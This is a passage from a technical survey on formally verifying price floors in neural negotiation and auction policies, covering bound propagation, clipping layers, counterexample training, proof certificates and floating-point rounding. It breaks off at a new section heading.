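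According to Mao and colleagues, only about 1% of neurons are unstable for the networks and pixel changes that researchers usually study. For a freight haulier's policy with 128 hidden neurons, that would be about one neuron and at most two cases to check. A claim about every possible negotiation could make most of the neurons unstable, and Zhou and colleagues note that each unstable neuron can double the worst-case search.

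*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) puts the limit of earlier verifiers at tens of neurons for global robustness, which is a claim about all inputs, compared with thousands for tools that check small regions. The gap is smaller for price floors because a floor involves only one run of the network. Global robustness concerns pairs of inputs, so the verifier has to consider two runs at once. For example, modern verifiers take seconds to prove Property 1 of ACAS Xu, which covers a large region and involves 300 neurons.

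Training can also reduce the number of unstable neurons directly, as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) proposed. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) encourages neurons to behave consistently throughout each region. In its tests, the share of claims a verifier could prove stayed high as the regions grew, while it dropped sharply for networks trained in other ways. Those regions were still small neighbourhoods of single images.

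### Depth in linear relaxation and in search

Later layers can shrink or magnify the error that an unstable neuron introduces. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, shows this for a simple network in which every layer has d neurons, no biases and equal positive weights. After the first hidden layer all values are at least zero, so every later neuron is stable and adds no new error. Each later layer multiplies the existing error by d times the weight. With 64 neurons per layer, weights of 1/512 divide the error by 8 at each layer, while weights of 1/8 multiply it by 8.

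The true output range changes by the same factor in this example, so the final bound need not become tighter or looser relative to that range. The error does change when measured in the units of the output, which for a seller would be money.

Tang also proved that substituting backward through more layers can give an arbitrarily worse bound than stopping at a later layer and using that layer's intervals. The analysis assumes interval limits for the neurons and the same slope for each neuron's upper and lower lines, so it doesn't directly cover CROWN with optimised slopes. Tang's algorithm avoids part of the problem by keeping the tighter of the interval and linear limits at each layer.

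*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) measured how linear-relaxation bounds improve as the region shrinks around the true minimum. Recomputing every neuron's limits for the smaller region gave a higher lower bound than keeping the old limits, and the gain was larger on a deep ACAS Xu network than on a shallow one. The limits of later neurons depend on those of earlier ones, so tighter limits near the input can tighten the limits in every later layer.

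The same work compared solving times. On the shallow network, which predicts vehicle collisions, most solvers decided all 500 claims in about ten seconds. On the deeper ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex decided 79% of 188 claims within two hours, and the best branch-and-bound method decided 98% within one hour. Depth may not explain the whole difference, because the collision claims covered small regions around training examples and some of the ACAS Xu claims covered very large ones.

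Bunel and colleagues ran a more controlled test, starting from a network with 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons and changing one property at a time. More inputs, wider layers and smaller margins all increased solving time. The trends were similar for almost all solvers, which suggests that some claims are hard in themselves and not only for a particular method, though the test covered only 27 networks.

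A deep network can be hard to search even when it has few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gives an output that meets a stated condition. Even approximating the lowest output to within a certain constant error is NP-hard.

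The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks for n yes-or-no answers that satisfy a list of conditions. A single number encodes the answers as base-4 digits after the point, with 1 for yes and 3 for no, so two answers can be encoded as 0.3125, 0.4375, 0.8125 or 0.9375. Successive layers extract the digits and check the conditions. Another part of the network returns zero only near the 2ⁿ valid numbers, so the numbers between them can't pass as solutions.

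The difficulty comes from depth, because the network needs more layers as the puzzle grows. Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify, but whether the same is true with two or three neurons per layer is still an open question for arbitrary inputs. A freight haulier's policy has only two hidden layers, so this result doesn't suggest that it would be hard to verify. A very deep policy could be hard to verify even if its only input were the time.

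### Policies that read the whole offer history

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each. If a bargaining policy processes past offers this way, each offer acts like another layer, so a long negotiation makes the calculation deep even if the network is small.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, found that the effect on interval bounds depends on how the network updates its memory. In one of their examples, the memory is a pair of numbers. Each step rotates the pair by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds the new input. If each input can vary by ε around zero, the memory always stays within about 4.7ε of zero, because the effect of old inputs fades. But the rotation causes wrapping, and after t steps the interval radius is

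2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

After 10 offers the radius is 13ε, and after 50 it is about 23,000ε.

Wrapping doesn't occur if each number in the memory is updated separately, by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 and adding a new term. Mamba, a recent type of sequence model, works this way. Given the intervals for the factors and the new terms, interval propagation then loses no precision from one step to the next, although it can still lose a great deal in computing those intervals.

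Xie and Alanwar tested small models that classify film reviews, with neutral text placed before each review. In separate-update models, lengthening this text from 256 to 4,096 words changed the typical looseness by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06. But the looseness was large at every length. Intervals overstated the effect of a small change by a factor of about 500 to 178,000, depending on the model.

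Intervals did much worse on LSTMs and GRUs, two older designs in which the memory also controls its own updates. The test measured the largest change to a single word that intervals could certify as harmless. For a word 16 places back, that change was typically at most about 1/8,000 of the figure for the nearest word. For words 128 or more places back, intervals could not certify any change. At 64 places back, CROWN still certified at least a tenth of the nearest word's figure on every review tested, but each bound took almost three minutes to compute.

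A negotiation could plausibly run to sixteen offers, so intervals alone would probably not prove a useful floor for a seller built on an LSTM. Proving a floor for every history is also harder than these tests, which changed one word slightly, because every past bid can take any value in its range.

In Mamba and similar models, interval training on short histories has another weakness. It can reduce the computed range by making part of the memory change more slowly, so that the effect of that part appears only in histories longer than those used in training. If the negotiation has a deadline, the owner can avoid this by training on histories of the maximum length.

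Without a deadline, the history could grow indefinitely. For models with separate updates, Xie and Alanwar derived bounds that hold for any number of repetitions of a fixed sequence, and the computation required doesn't depend on that number. They also derived bounds for every sequence made from a given set of words, but in their tests these were informative mainly when the set contained a single word. In bargaining, a single-word set would correspond to a buyer who keeps repeating the same bid.

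## Floors proved after training and floors built into the network

The owner of a policy can avoid the problem of loose bounds by ending the network with a layer that makes low offers impossible. If f is the learned offer function and c is the threshold, the new policy asks

c + max(0, f − c).

Adding one neuron can change a network's output from f to c + ReLU(f − c), which equals f when f is at least c, and c otherwise. This is known as clipping. A ReLU never returns less than 0, so interval propagation proves a floor of c however deep the network is and however loose the bounds on f are. Without clipping, thousands of splits may fail to prove the same floor, which is a serious objection to verifying a floor after training.

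### One extra neuron

For the two-neuron seller with c = 45, interval propagation puts f between 30 and 70, so f − 45 lies between −15 and 25. The ReLU turns this into 0 to 25, so the ask lies between 45 and 70. Twelve extra layers in front of the network lowered the interval lower bound on f to −2,490, but the lower bound on the clipped ask would still be 45. Clipping at 45 doesn't change any of the seller's prices, because the true minimum is 50.

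CROWN can again do worse than intervals if it uses a poor slope. Its lower bound on f is 60 − 20t. The usual rule gives the new neuron's lower line a slope of 1, so the lower bound on the ask is also 60 − 20t. At the deadline this bound is 40, while a slope of 0 gives a bound of 45.

Clipping doesn't limit what the policy can learn. Suppose the ideal offer function never goes below 45 and a network approximates it to within δ. Raising any network values below 45 to 45 brings them closer to the ideal ones, so the clipped network is also within δ. *HardNet* (2024) proves that more general limits on a network's outputs don't reduce its expressive power either.

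The threshold can also vary with the situation, for example when the seller's goods lose value over time. *CAffNet* (2026) guarantees linear limits that depend on the input and proves that its networks can still approximate any suitable function.

With several issues, the layer can replace a forbidden offer with the nearest permitted one, as *Pinet* (2025) does for a wide class of limits. For example, the agent that values its shares of three issues with weights 1, 2 and 3 wants offers worth at least 4. If its network proposes to keep only the third issue, the offer is worth 3. The nearest permitted offer keeps 0.2 of the first issue, 0.4 of the second and all of the third. If a policy instead scores a list of possible offers, the owner can delete the forbidden ones.

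### A smooth floor

A scaled sigmoid gives a floor without a sharp corner. The sigmoid σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) turns any number g into a number between 0 and 1. If the seller's network returns g instead of a price, the formula

45 + 25σ(g)

keeps every ask between 45 and 70. For example, g = 0 gives 57.50 and g = −1.39 gives about 50. The sigmoid rises with g, so interval propagation proves this floor too. Unlike clipping, the formula has to be in place during training. Applied to the finished seller's asks, which run from 50 to 70, it would return almost exactly 70 every time.

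Some learned negotiators already have limits of this kind. The freight hauliers' pricing formula can't return anything below the worst deal the haulier may accept, so range analysis has nothing to add to that particular floor. Chang used a sigmoid to keep the centre of the offer distribution between 0 and 1, although a random draw from the distribution can still fall outside. The hand-written opponents in the same experiments had a minimum in their formula:

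target = minimum + (maximum − minimum)·(1 − F(t)),

where F(t) rises from 0 to 1 as the deadline approaches.

### What clipping does to training

Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the result. Suppose the seller's learned part returns 40 in a situation where the best ask would be 52. The clipped ask is 45, and it would still be 45 if the learned part returned 40.1, so this situation contributes nothing to the weight updates.

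*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) illustrates this problem in reinforcement learning with a small network that has a single numeric output. It solves the problem by separating the weight updates from the step that enforces the limits. *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead penalizes the raw output only when it is outside the limits, which pushes it back towards them.

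The sigmoid's gradient never vanishes completely, but it can become very small. A small change in g changes the ask by that amount times

(ask − 45)(70 − ask)/25.

The slope of the squashing function is 6.25 in the middle of the range, 0.96 at an ask of 46 and 0.1 at an ask of 45.1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2015), agents with smoothly squashed outputs never learned a simulated soccer task, but agents trained with a method that reverses updates when an output passes its limits did learn it. A bargaining policy that sets only one price may be easier to train than those agents.

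Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, propose a smooth layer for policies with several outputs. It pulls each raw output towards a fixed permitted point, so different raw outputs always give different decisions. The drawback is that the policy can approach a limit but never reach it. This hardly matters for a seller, since an ask of 45.01 is nearly as good as one of 45.

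The owner can also train the policy without a floor and clip its offers afterward. The clipping then doesn't affect the gradients, but training can't adapt the policy to the floor.

### Offers that bunch at the floor

If the threshold is above the learned part's true minimum, clipping produces the same ask in many situations. With c = 55, the seller asks exactly 55 in about 14% of the box, including everywhere at the deadline. Against a steady bid of 0.5, the ask falls from 70 halfway through the negotiation to 55 at seven eighths and stays there, so a buyer who sees this can guess the floor.

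*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) raises the concern that buyers' agents may reveal a private budget by clipping their offers at it. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, prediction models estimated the budget to within 5% of the normalised scale in 82% to 83% of cases. This fell to between 33% and 40% when the agent added random noise to its offers but still clipped them at the budget. Most of the leak therefore came from the pattern of concessions rather than the clipping. But these negotiations lasted only three rounds, and longer ones would give more opportunities to notice a ceiling.

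Rani suggests clipping at a public value that is at least as high as the budget. This hides the budget better but no longer stops the agent from offering more than it. A buyer who wants both protections would need a public ceiling below the budget, and would lose some acceptable deals. Similarly, a seller with a reservation value of 45 could clip at 50.

### What the learned part would have asked

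A built-in floor doesn't show how the rest of the network behaves. If the two-neuron seller and the earlier variant whose ask could fall to 30 are both clipped at 45, interval analysis certifies the same lower bound of 45 for each. But the clipped variant asks 45 in situations where the original asks about 50. The floor makes the variant sell at the reservation value instead of at a loss, without correcting the fault that lowers its ask.

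Range analysis of f, the learned part before the clipping layer, can distinguish the two sellers. A certified lower bound of 50 on the original's f shows that clipping at 45 never takes effect, so no asks bunch there. If the bound is below 45, the owner can use branch and bound to look for situations where f falls below 45, and then retrain it.

A floor also doesn't constrain how asks in different situations compare. A seller might want a guarantee that a higher bid never brings a lower ask. At half time, a higher bid can bring a lower ask from the two-neuron seller, even with clipping at 45.

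Some rules that sound relational are floors. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the prompt for language-model buyers includes a rule never to lower their own offer from one round to the next. A prompt can't guarantee this, but if a network takes the previous offer as an input, a last layer can enforce the rule by using that offer as the floor. The rule about higher bids is different because it compares the actual situation with one that didn't occur.

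### When to build the floor in

If the owner cooperates, knows the threshold and cares only about the final price, building the floor into the network is better than proving it afterwards. It takes almost no computation and leaves every permitted ask unchanged. Interval training, by contrast, left one image classifier 18 percentage points less accurate than adversarial training did.

For very large models, a fixed rule may be the only realistic option. Shea and Yu's used-car negotiator combines the language model GPT-3.5 with a value network of 50 encoder and 50 decoder layers, and is far too large to verify exactly. In the last turn, a rule sets the offer at $100 above the reservation price, unless the opponent has already offered more.

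A buyer can't add a layer to the seller's network, and neither can an auditor who has to assess a policy as it stands. A marketplace that passes offers between the parties could clip them without changing anyone's network, but only if both sides accept its rules. Otherwise, proving the floor requires analysing the learned weights.

### Auction networks with a built-in limit

The closest published work concerns auctions, where networks also set prices. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) studied networks that take bids and return each bidder's payment and chance of winning each item. They wanted to know how much a bidder could gain by lying about what the items are worth, a quantity called regret. An auction with no regret is strategyproof, meaning honest bidding is always best.

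Their integer program finds the exact regret for one valuation profile, meaning one set of true values for all the bidders. It covers every bid one bidder could make while the others' bids stay fixed, and must be run again for each new profile. A similar check on the seller would prove the floor for every bid at one moment in the negotiation, but not at the next.

The networks also had to ensure that honest bidders never pay more than their winnings are worth to them. This requirement is a price ceiling, like a buyer's, and two of the three designs had it built in. The table gives averages for one bidder and two items, each worth up to 1.

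| Payment ceiling | Training favours stable neurons | Solve time | Regret found by search | Certified regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | no | 25.6 s | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Built in | yes | 7.2 s | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Learned, then clipped | yes | 0.034 s | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The search followed the gradient for 1,000 steps and found 70% to 84% of the certified regret. Curry and colleagues used different random profiles for the two measurements, so the percentages are approximate, but the same pattern appeared with two bidders. A few profiles had a regret of about 0.1, far above the average.

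The first drop in solve time came from a training term that encourages stable neurons, which need no on-off switch in the integer program. For a neuron whose input has interval limits l and u, the term adds

−tanh(1 + u·l)

to the quantity that training minimises. It is close to −1 when l and u have the same sign and are far from zero, and close to 1 when zero lies well inside the interval. For each of the seller's hidden neurons, with limits of −1 and 1, it is 0. Revenue fell from 0.593 to 0.569 with this term, although part of the higher figure may have come from the first network's larger regret.

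The second drop came from removing the built-in ceiling, which limited each payment to a fraction of the value of the bidder's expected winnings. The network output both the fraction and the winnings, and multiplying two unknowns takes the problem outside ordinary mixed-integer linear programming and makes it much harder to solve. Curry and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate one with the ceiling, let its payments vary freely to avoid vanishing gradients, and clipped them after training. Before clipping, payments exceeded the ceiling in about 5.5% of profiles, by at most 0.0053.

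A guarantee built into the architecture can make another property harder to prove. The size of the effect varies. With two bidders, the solve time fell only from 5.8 to 5.5 seconds for the first bidder, but from 7.5 to 2.5 seconds for the second. Clipping a seller's ask at a fixed threshold shouldn't cause this problem, because it adds one ReLU and no products. A sigmoid scaled between two limits that both depend on the situation would reintroduce products.

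### Training on counterexamples

*Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) comes closer to a range proof for a whole input region. A group decides whether to build a shared project, such as a bridge, and a small ReLU network helps set what each member pays or receives. The payments must never leave a deficit, whatever the members say the project is worth to them. This requirement puts a lower limit on the sum of several network outputs, and an efficiency target puts an upper limit on it.

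An integer program finds the set of reported values that violates each limit the most, and these counterexamples go into later training batches. Each batch contains the 16 latest counterexamples, 16 older ones, 16 random cases and a few chosen by hand. It includes older counterexamples because fixing one violation can bring back another.

If a deficit of at most ε remains after training, adding ε/n to the network's output for each of the n members removes it. A seller could similarly raise every ask by a fixed amount. If the threshold is 55 and the policy's true minimum ask is 50, adding 5 is enough, but a seller who knew only CROWN's lower bound of 40 would have to add 15. Clipping at 55 changes only the asks below 55, so it seems the better repair for a single price.

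For a group of ten, the exact calculation showed that one mechanism preserved at least 68.5% of the best possible total benefit. A test on 10,000 random cases overestimated this minimum at 76.5%. The exact method needs one switch for each neuron and each member, so Guo used networks with 2 to 20 hidden neurons. With 6 neurons, the practical limit was about 20 members.

### Verifying a rule over all bids

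In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) used networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to decide who wins a single item. They exactly verified the relational claim that a winner who raises their bid still wins if the other bids stay the same. When this holds, the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, which amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it offer based on the other bids.

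The integer program contains two copies of the network, one with the original bid and one with the higher bid. For each pair of a winner and a possible replacement, it searches for the largest increase that makes the winner lose. If the largest increase is zero or no such case exists for every pair, the claim holds for all bids. Two bidders require 4 programs, and five bidders require 25.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 65 distributions of bidders' values: 40 random, 7 from magic squares, 12 adversarial, 3 based on real market data and 3 with smooth formulas. On the 17 random and magic-square distributions for two bidders, average revenue was 0.26% below an upper limit that no valid auction can generally reach. The best verified competitor was 2.7% below it. With five bidders, the gaps were 0.87% and 2.8%. A simple second-price auction with a minimum price did slightly better than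 that competitor, with a gap of 2.4%.

On all but two distributions, retraining from scratch was enough when a network failed verification, and at least 6 out of 10 attempts succeeded. The other two distributions were adversarial, and for these Guo and colleagues trained on counterexamples and then repaired the remaining failures. After the bids arrive, another integer program finds the highest bid at which the apparent winner would lose, and the repair raises the price to at least that level.

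With these techniques, the best revenue on the two distributions rose from 0.435 to 0.444 and from 0.452 to 0.463. Since 0.444 exceeds the estimated upper limit of 0.440, simulation noise must account for some of that gain.

With the 20-neuron layers, a full trial, including training, took a few minutes on the most closely studied distributions when no repair was needed. Verification alone took 21 to 100 minutes with five bidders for the competitor's networks, which had two layers of 50 neurons.

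Here, building the property into the network was a poor substitute for verifying it. Some architectures guarantee the rule by requiring a bidder's score to rise with the bidder's own bid and never rise with anyone else's. With five bidders, these architectures lost 3.3% to 3.4% of revenue, even after Guo and colleagues adapted their training method to them. Part of the loss may come from a slightly different training target, but the architectures also exclude some good auctions. For example, if a high bid from one bidder suggests that the other values the item less, the seller should lower the other's price. These networks can't do that, and in one such case they lose a third of the revenue. Building in a price floor by clipping doesn't have this drawback, because it excludes only the offers that the owner wants to forbid.

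### Could anyone verify a published negotiator?

A search of preprints found no range proof for a bargaining or negotiation policy. The sizes of published networks give some idea of whether such a proof would be feasible.

| Network | Inputs | Size | Exact result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's payment functions | 2 to 19 | 2 to 20 hidden neurons | Limits over all reported values |
| Guo and colleagues' auctions | 2 to 5 | 2 layers of 20 | Winning rule over all bids |
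| Curry and colleagues' main auctions | 2 or 4 | 1 or 2 shared layers of 128 | Regret for one profile at a time |
| Freight hauliers' policies | several | 2 layers of 64 | None found |
| Chang's single-issue negotiator | 2 | Hidden state of 512 | None found |
| Chang's three-issue negotiator | 4 | Hidden state of 512 | None found |

Chang's networks are wider than the auction networks, but they have few inputs. The negotiations last at most 20 rounds, so time takes only 20 values. In the single-issue case, the opponent's offer is the only continuous input. Cutting its range into 1,000 parts in each round gives 20,000 intervals, and an ordinary computer could probably bound the network's output on all of them within a minute. With three issues, cutting each share into 16 parts gives 81,920 boxes, which is still manageable, though the bounds might be too loose without further splitting.

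The layers use ReLU6, a version of the ReLU that stops rising at 6. A verifier can write it as max(0, z) − max(0, z − 6), which uses two ReLUs per neuron. The final sigmoid is increasing, so a lower bound on its input gives a lower bound on its output. The random draw is a bigger problem, but the owner could use the centre of the distribution as the offer or clip the offer after the draw. Clipping would guarantee the floor without any analysis of the network.

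## Certificates that the other party can check

Suppose the seller has proved that its network never asks below 45 and wants a buyer to believe it. The buyer can take the seller's word, run a verifier on the network, or check a certificate. A certificate records the proof so that a simple program can confirm it without repeating the search that found it.

The seller's word is weak evidence, because a seller who wants buyers to stop holding out for a lower price has a reason to claim a floor even if none exists. A buyer who runs a verifier doesn't have to trust the seller, but needs the policy's weights, about as much computing time as the original search, and confidence in a large program. Three of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested on planted violations reported false claims as proved, so some of that confidence would be misplaced. A buyer who checks a certificate instead still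 needs the weights, but has to trust only the checker.

### The certificate for the two-neuron seller

Branch and bound proved the seller's floor with two splits. The certificate consists of those splits and one linear inequality for each of the three parts:

- If t + b − 1 ≤ 0, the ask is at least 60 − 10t + 10b.
- If t + b − 1 ≥ 0 and t − b ≤ 0, the ask is at least 90 − 20t − 20b.
- If t + b − 1 ≥ 0 and t − b ≥ 0, the ask is at least 90 − 40t.

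The buyer first confirms that the parts cover the whole box, which they do because every number is at most zero or at least zero.

Next, the buyer derives each inequality from the weights. In the first part, the first neuron returns 0. The second neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output is at most (t − b + 1)/2, and 70 − 10(t − b + 1) equals 60 − 10t + 10b. In the other two parts, each neuron returns either 0 or its own input, so the formulas follow by substitution.

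Finally, the buyer finds the lowest value of each formula over the box by setting every input to its worse limit:

60 − 10·1 + 10·0 = 50

90 − 20·1 − 20·1 = 50

90 − 40·1 = 50

All three values are at least 45, so the floor holds. The buyer doesn't need to know why the verifier split on the first neuron, or how many other splits it tried.

In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, Gokavarapu (2025) gives a general definition of the numbers that justify such a bound. Write the known constraints as Av ≤ d, where v lists all the variables, and suppose the claim is that gᵀv ≤ β. A certificate is a list λ of multipliers, none of them negative, with

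λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀd ≤ β.

The multipliers combine the known constraints into the claimed one. In the third part above, the certificate is the multiplier 40. Multiplying t ≤ 1 by 40 gives 40t ≤ 40, so 90 − 40t is at least 50.

The seller's floor also has a certificate without splits, because the bounds in Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' relaxation prove it directly. This certificate is shorter, but the checker needs another rule for bounding a neuron by its separate inputs. Each extra rule can shorten certificates but makes the checker longer and so harder to trust.

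### Why a floor can need a much longer proof than a violation

A single situation in which the ask is below the threshold is enough to prove a violation. The buyer can check it by running the network once, however long it took to find.

VNN-COMP 2026 could therefore ask for a counterexample with every reported violation, but it required no evidence for a "proved" verdict. A wrong "proved" verdict is detected only if someone knows of a counterexample, such as one planted in the contest's soundness benchmark. The penalty for wrong verdicts deters careless developers but doesn't show that any particular proof is correct.

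A proof of a floor has to cover every situation. With k unstable neurons, the tree of splits can have up to 2ᵏ leaves, and each leaf needs its own inequality. A cleverer format might avoid this for many networks, but probably not for all. As Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, if every true claim of this kind had a short proof, then NP would equal coNP, meaning that any question whose "yes" answers have short proofs would also have short proofs for its "no" answers. Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, though this is a major open problem. If they are right, some networks have true floors with no short proof in any format.

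A small policy with two inputs and one hidden layer of 64 neurons has at most 2,081 linear pieces, so its certificate never needs more than 2,081 leaves, one for each piece.

### Proof trees in Marabou

Isac and colleagues added certificates to the verifier Marabou, which solves a linear program for each part. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced certificates. Marabou works by contradiction, so to prove the threshold of 45 it assumes that some ask f is at most 45 and shows that this is impossible in every part.

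For the seller, the network's equations are

f + 20h1 + 20h2 − 70 = 0

t + b − 1 − z1 = 0

t − b − z2 = 0

where h1 and h2 are the neurons' outputs. The certificate for a leaf is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying and adding the equations gives a new equation that every real situation must satisfy. If the limits on the variables force its left side below zero, the part contains no violation. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints contradict each other.

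| Part | Multipliers | Left side | Its highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | 1, 0, 0 | f + 20h2 − 70 | 45 + 20 − 70 = −5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 1, 20, 0 | f + 20t + 20b − 90 | 45 + 40 − 90 = −5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 1, 20, 20 | f + 40t − 90 | 45 + 40 − 90 = −5 |

The first row uses the bound h2 ≤ 1, which follows from z2 ≤ 1 and the shape of the ReLU. Linear equations alone can't express that shape. Marabou records such bounds as lemmas, each with its own multipliers and the name of the rule that justifies it.

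The checker walks through the tree from the root. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two sides of one ReLU and updates the limits on the variables. It then checks the lemmas, and at each leaf it multiplies, adds and checks the sign of the result. None of this requires division, so the checker is less prone to rounding errors.

A verifier can tighten the limits on its variables many thousands of times, and storing a proof of each change would use too much memory. Marabou instead keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify the current lower limit and one to justify the upper, and overwrites each list when its limit improves.

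Isac and colleagues tested this on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou proved 113 claims, producing more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker accepted every leaf for 97 of the claims. It rejected 77 leaves across the other 16, probably because of rounding in Marabou's calculations. A slower, more exact solver then confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts on those 16 claims were still correct. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original search.

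The certificates didn't, however, cover the step in which Marabou simplifies the problem before the search. A buyer would have to trust that simplification or ask the seller to switch it off. The test also left out some of Marabou's faster methods for tightening limits, because they couldn't yet produce proofs.

### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou stores lemmas as soon as it finds them, and many turn out to be useless. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove these in two stages. When Marabou finishes a leaf, the program traces which lemmas the contradiction depends on, then which earlier lemmas those depend on, and can delete the rest.

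The second stage uses the slack in each contradiction. In the seller's table, the left side is at most −5, but any negative number would be enough. The proof for the first part would still work if the known limit on h2 were 1.2 instead of 1, since 45 + 24 − 70 = −1, so a lemma that lowered the limit from 1.2 to 1 would be unnecessary. The program sorts the lemmas by how much they contribute and drops those that contribute least until it has used up the slack. A threshold well below the true minimum can therefore have a smaller certificate, and it is also easier to prove.

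The table gives averages over the problems that every version of the program solved. A proof vector is one list of multipliers for a leaf or a lemma.

| Benchmark | Proof vectors before | After | Checking time before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Cersyve (controllers) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
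| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| CORA (digit images) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

Minimisation made verification itself up to 24% slower, but it used much less memory. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original program ran out on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. With the first stage alone, it never ran out, and it finished 107 proofs instead of 82.

The safeNLP networks are close in size to a freight haulier's policy, and each of their proof vectors has about 260 entries. An average certificate therefore contains at most 2.6 million numbers, or about 20 megabytes, and less if the file omits zeros. A buyer could download and check it before a negotiation. But the safeNLP claims cover smaller regions than a whole negotiation, so proving a price floor might require a larger tree.

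Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose another way to save space in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. The verifier merges similar neurons into a smaller network whose outputs are intervals that contain the original network's outputs. The certificate has one proof that the merging is valid and another that the smaller network's outputs never fall below the threshold. Elboher and colleagues describe the method as work in progress and report no measurements.

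### Checking the checker

A buyer who relies on a certificate has to trust the checker instead of the verifier, and the checker could also have bugs. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't make it accept a false contradiction. It was about 150 times slower than the original checker but took less than 40 minutes on every example they ran. They had proved some of the linear algebra it relies on, but not yet that the whole program is correct.

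The checker might also read a different network from the one in use. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file, and verify the exported version, and a small difference in conventions can change what the network computes. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining a network once in the proof language Lean and using that definition to run, train and verify it.

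TorchLean can compute simple bounds itself and can also check certificates from outside programs such as α,β-CROWN. These certificates contain the limits on each neuron, the linear bounds, the chosen slopes and any neuron splits. Lean repeats the steps with those values and accepts the result only if the numbers match. The outside program can use any search method or hardware, because a wrong answer would fail the check.

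On a classifier with a single linear layer, checks averaged 0.032 milliseconds and confirmed 318 of 360 test images. Networks with hidden layers were harder to verify. Of 30 claims about digit classifiers, Lean's own CROWN calculation proved 6, in 14 seconds with optimised slopes, while an outside α-CROWN program produced bounds good enough to prove 13, in about 8 seconds. George and colleagues count the outside results as proved only once Lean has replayed them.

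The 30-claim test used Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, which Lean's logical core can't check, so even this result depends on an assumption about how the computer rounds.

### Rounding in the network and in the proof

Rounding can affect both the proof and the network it describes. Exact arithmetic in the checker keeps rounding from affecting the proof, but the deployed seller still rounds its prices.

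The two-neuron seller shows that rounding can make a proved claim false. Suppose a program computes the ask in single precision by subtracting 20·h1 from 70 and then subtracting 20·h2 from the result. At t = 1 and b = 0.25 + 2⁻²², the exact ask is 50, but the program rounds the result of the first subtraction to a multiple of 2⁻¹⁷ and returns about 49.999996. A program that adds the two reductions before subtracting them returns exactly 50. The certificate for the threshold 50 is correct for the mathematical function f, but the first program violates the threshold.

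Four millionths of a unit is negligible, and the seller could claim 49.99 instead. The general remedy is to find a δ such that the deployed price is always within δ of the exact price, and then prove that the exact price is at least c + δ.

Murray (2026) does something similar for classifiers in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The method bounds how quickly the exact outputs can change and, separately, how far rounding can move the outputs at any input in the region. It also rules out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format. The proofs are in the theorem prover Rocq, but a separate Python program applies them, and nobody has formally verified that program.

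Rounding errors are small in ordinary networks. Murray looked for cases where three normally trained image classifiers violated certificates from a verified program that assumes exact arithmetic. Murray found such cases for all three, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of the test images at the distances people normally use found none. However, Murray also shows that an owner the buyer has no reason to trust could choose weights that cause a verifier to give a wrong result if it ignores rounding.

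Accounting for rounding can therefore matter more to a buyer than to the seller, who knows how the network was produced. On most of the models Murray tested, it eliminated few certificates, and each check took milliseconds. Simulating the rounding exactly takes far longer. For George and colleagues, one step of a controller-design task took about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's explicit model of single precision and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

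A built-in floor avoids most of this difficulty. If a network outputs c + max(0, f − c) and the computer can represent c exactly, rounding can't push the result below c, because the exact sum is at least c and rounding to the nearest number the computer can represent never moves it past c.

### Why an owner would hide the weights

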